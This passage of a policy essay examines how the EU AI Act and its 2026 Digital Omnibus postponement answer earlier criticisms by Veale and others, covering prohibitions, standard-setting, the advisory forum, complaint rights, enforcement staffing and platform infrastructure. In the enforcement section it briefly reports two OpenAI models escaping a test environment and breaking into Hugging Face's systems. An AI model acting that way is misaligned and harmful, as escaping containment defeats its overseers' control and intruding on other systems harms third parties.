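The April 2021 proposal kept the risk-based approach the expert group had recommended. It took much of its wording from a 2008 decision on product safety, so the Act treats software that screens job applicants much like a lift or a toy. The maker checks the product against legal requirements, marks it "CE" and can then sell it throughout the EU.

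The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Two years later, the EU postponed the most demanding part of the law through an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote on 16 June 2026. The Official Journal published the omnibus on 24 July, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that it would enter into force three days later. The timetable is now as follows:

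| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, and rules on governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
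| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts |

The rules in the last two rows were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. As of December 2026, no company has had to follow the high-risk rules, so they can be judged only on their text.

Some critics think the EU made the opposite mistake to the one Veale feared. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus mainly provided extra time. If she is right, the EU should have paid more attention to the expert group's warnings about prescriptive rules.

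### Prohibited uses

The group's best-known proposal, a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, became law. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists social scoring as one of nine prohibited practices.

The expert group had wanted to prohibit mass scoring of people's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity", but the Act's 2021 draft covered only scores of trustworthiness used by or for public authorities. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw no clear reason to limit the ban to public authorities, since a company that controls deliveries, telecommunications or transport can also do serious harm by excluding someone.

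In the final Article 5, lawmakers extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. The ban applies only if a score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The Act classes ordinary credit scoring as high-risk rather than banning it.

The group had left most other red lines to later talks with stakeholders, and several of them also became law. Metzinger had given four examples of red lines that, by his account, industry members kept out of the Ethics Guidelines. The Act bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It does not cover the fourth example, autonomous weapons, because it does not apply to military systems.

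The restriction on facial recognition is weaker than it sounds. The 2021 draft still let police use live systems to look for missing children, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, and the final law keeps similar exceptions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that authorising even one such use means installing equipment that the police could later use for something else. Their point applies to cameras the kind of argument Veale made about infrastructure in 2020.

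On emotion recognition, lawmakers moved towards Veale's position by telling people when not to use AI, partly because it might not work. The draft Act only required users of emotion recognition systems to tell people about them. According to the 2021 analysis, this risked legitimising a practice with "little-to-no scientific basis". The final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, and its recitals give doubts about the science as one reason.

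Veale's complaint about how the group framed problems applies almost unchanged to the Act. For the uses it permits, the Act mostly regulates how a system works and seldom addresses whether the system is needed. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy most high-risk systems. They have to describe the process, the people affected, the risks and the human oversight, but they don't have to compare the system with a solution that uses no AI. A hospital that buys software to predict missed appointments would probably not have to do this assessment at all, because the software is unlikely to count as high-risk. The European Commission still presents the Act as part of a package to strengthen the "uptake" of AI.

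### Who writes the detailed rules?

The Act's requirements for high-risk AI are broad. For example, training data must be sufficiently representative, but the Act doesn't specify how a company should measure this. The Commission therefore asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards that fill in the detail. A provider that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it has met the legal requirements unless they find otherwise.

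The standards are voluntary, but following them is cheaper and safer for providers than interpreting the law on their own. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore argued that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur, and they objected to leaving it to "arcane electrical standardisation bodies with no fundamental rights experience". Outside checks are also rare, since most providers of high-risk systems outside regulated products assess themselves.

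The arrangement raises accountability questions because technical standards contain value judgements. A standard on bias, for example, might have to set an acceptable difference in error rates between men and women. The European Parliament has no binding veto over such standards. EU law requires the standards bodies to encourage consumer and social groups to take part, but these groups often lack the money and experience to do so.

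Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Published counts put business at between 44% and half of the expert group, though the 2021 analysis gives a higher figure of two thirds. National standards bodies vote on the final text of a standard, so a majority on the committee does not settle the content. Technical standards also need engineers who build the systems. But the people who draft a text have a lot of influence over which options others vote on.

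The EU has used harmonised standards to regulate products since 1985, so AI companies did not invent the system for their own benefit. The Act was new in applying it to fundamental rights. Industry still has a stronger position in standard-setting than it had in the expert group, because the Commission could ignore the group's advice, while a harmonised standard has legal effect.

The standards are also late. In May 2023 the Commission requested them by April 2025, and it later extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. The omnibus cites the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which also delays the protections they provide.

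Most specialists in one survey opposed this reliance on industry. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps where experts agree and disagree. Of the 203 people invited in 2024, 29 took part. In the second round, which had 19 respondents, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. The result reflects the views of a small group of academics, policymakers and campaigners. Only one respondent in that round came from industry, and a panel with more companies might well have answered differently.

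### Seats and complaints

The Act does more to balance interests than the 2018 arrangements did. Article 67 creates a forum to advise the Commission and the member states. Its membership has to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, small and large companies. The expert group had no such rule. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat, as do CEN and CENELEC.

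The advisory forum was slow to start. Applications closed in September 2025, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. In April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers were still asking when it would begin. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) describes the forum as the only formal mechanism for civil society to take part in implementing the Act. The Commission is supposed to consult the forum when requesting standards, but it sent and revised its main request before the forum existed.

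At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that one, from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views, while the other, from the Portuguese AI company Starkdata, represents commercial ones.

This answers much of the complaint about companies outnumbering campaigners, but it does less for the low-level experts. The Commission appoints members from stakeholders with "recognised expertise in the field of AI", and a warehouse worker is unlikely to have that recognition. A union or charity might speak for the worker, if it has the staff to take part.

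The final AI Act gave people affected by AI a way to complain, which the 2021 draft had not. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned that, without one, regulators that failed to act would face no pressure from the people affected. In data protection, individual complaints had led to important court rulings against powerful companies. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI. The right to complain is still weaker than under the GDPR, because the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and the Act itself gives the complainant no right to go to court if the authority does nothing.

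### Enforcement capacity

The Act directly addresses the resources of national authorities, a subject Veale found the expert group reluctant to discuss. Article 70 requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, including enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on whether these resources are adequate.

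Governments have been slow to take even the first step of naming the authorities, which was due by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, the Commission listed national contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). That month, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that capacity constraints and fragmented national structures were making enforcement difficult. Denmark still had no designated supervisor in August, so Danes had no national route for complaints, as B.T. (2026) pointed out in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*.

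These figures are a better measure of whether countries have done the paperwork than of whether they can enforce the Act, since a country with capable regulators may be late to name one, and another may name one that has no money. But the figures give little support to the Commission's early estimate that enforcement would take between one and 25 extra full-time staff at national level. The 2021 analysis had called this estimate "dangerously optimistic" and noted that the larger data protection authorities employ hundreds of people.

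The Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office's staff is small for such strong powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports more than 140 employees, over 40 of them working on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone.

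An early test came in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but it had also faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

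The Act's history supports Veale's concern most clearly on enforcement. Lawmakers avoided the omission he criticised by writing a duty to fund regulators into the law, but many governments were then slow to act on it. Asked which of six options would keep AI regulation effective as technology changes, the Delphi panel gave the highest score to resources for the AI Office and national authorities, and the lowest to regulatory sandboxes, which the expert group had recommended.

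### Infrastructure and power

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models goes some way towards regulating the companies with the most computing power. Providers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could cause systemic risks. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce those risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

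This part of the law treats computing power as a sign that a model may be dangerous. The Act is not meant to change who owns computing power, and it leaves the tracking and experiments that Veale included in "infrastructure" mostly to other laws. For instance, its list of high-risk uses does not include advertising auctions.

The ban on manipulative AI could in principle cover some of these practices. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the draft version to have little effect, because it required proof of intent and of physical or psychological harm. An app designed to hold a child's attention may do damage gradually, with no single event serious enough to count. The final ban also covers systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended it, but the harm has to be significant, so gradual damage is still hard to bring under it.

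The EU addressed market power in the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which applies to the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. It restricts them from combining personal data from different services without consent. It also requires large messaging services to interoperate with smaller ones on request, and dominant search engines to share search and click data with rivals on fair terms.

The Data Act of 2023 lets users of connected products, such as cars and machines, obtain the data from those products. They can pass it to another company, for example an independent repair shop, but not to a gatekeeper. The law also makes it easier to switch cloud providers. Together, the two laws go well beyond the expert group's suggestion that governments "consider" a regime for access to data.

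EU law as a whole therefore did address power, and it would be unfair to judge it by the AI Act alone. The 2021 analysis recommended reading the Commission's digital proposals together. There is a good case for dividing the rules between laws, since a gatekeeper's power over its users can be a problem whether or not it uses AI. The drawback is that one authority may examine a model while another examines the business it serves, which is the separation Veale had warned against.

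Opinion is divided on whether the EU should go further. In the Delphi study, 58% agreed that the EU should proactively regulate the infrastructure, computing power and chips needed for AI, just short of the 60% that Ojanen and colleagues required for a low level of consensus. They also warned that such rules could quickly become obsolete if models came to need less computing power. Their question was about hardware, so it did not directly measure support for Veale's wider idea of infrastructure.

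In his recent work, Veale analyses the new laws in detail without giving up that idea. His publications list for 2026 includes a chapter on smartphone infrastructure and another, written with João Pedro Quintais, on the duties of general-purpose model providers. *Rights for Those Who Unwillingly, Unknowingly and Unidentifiably Compute!*, first posted in 2023 and listed under 2025, returns to the calculations that companies spread across people's phones and examines whether the Digital Markets Act, the Data Act and the GDPR help owners who object to taking part.

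He also questions how much rights of access to data can achieve. In *Denied by Design*, another chapter first posted in 2023, Veale argues that platforms are encrypting the workings of their recommendation systems as well as people's messages. Even the developers may then have little data about how their systems behave. A law can order a platform to open its records to researchers, but this will not help much if the platform has designed its system to keep none.
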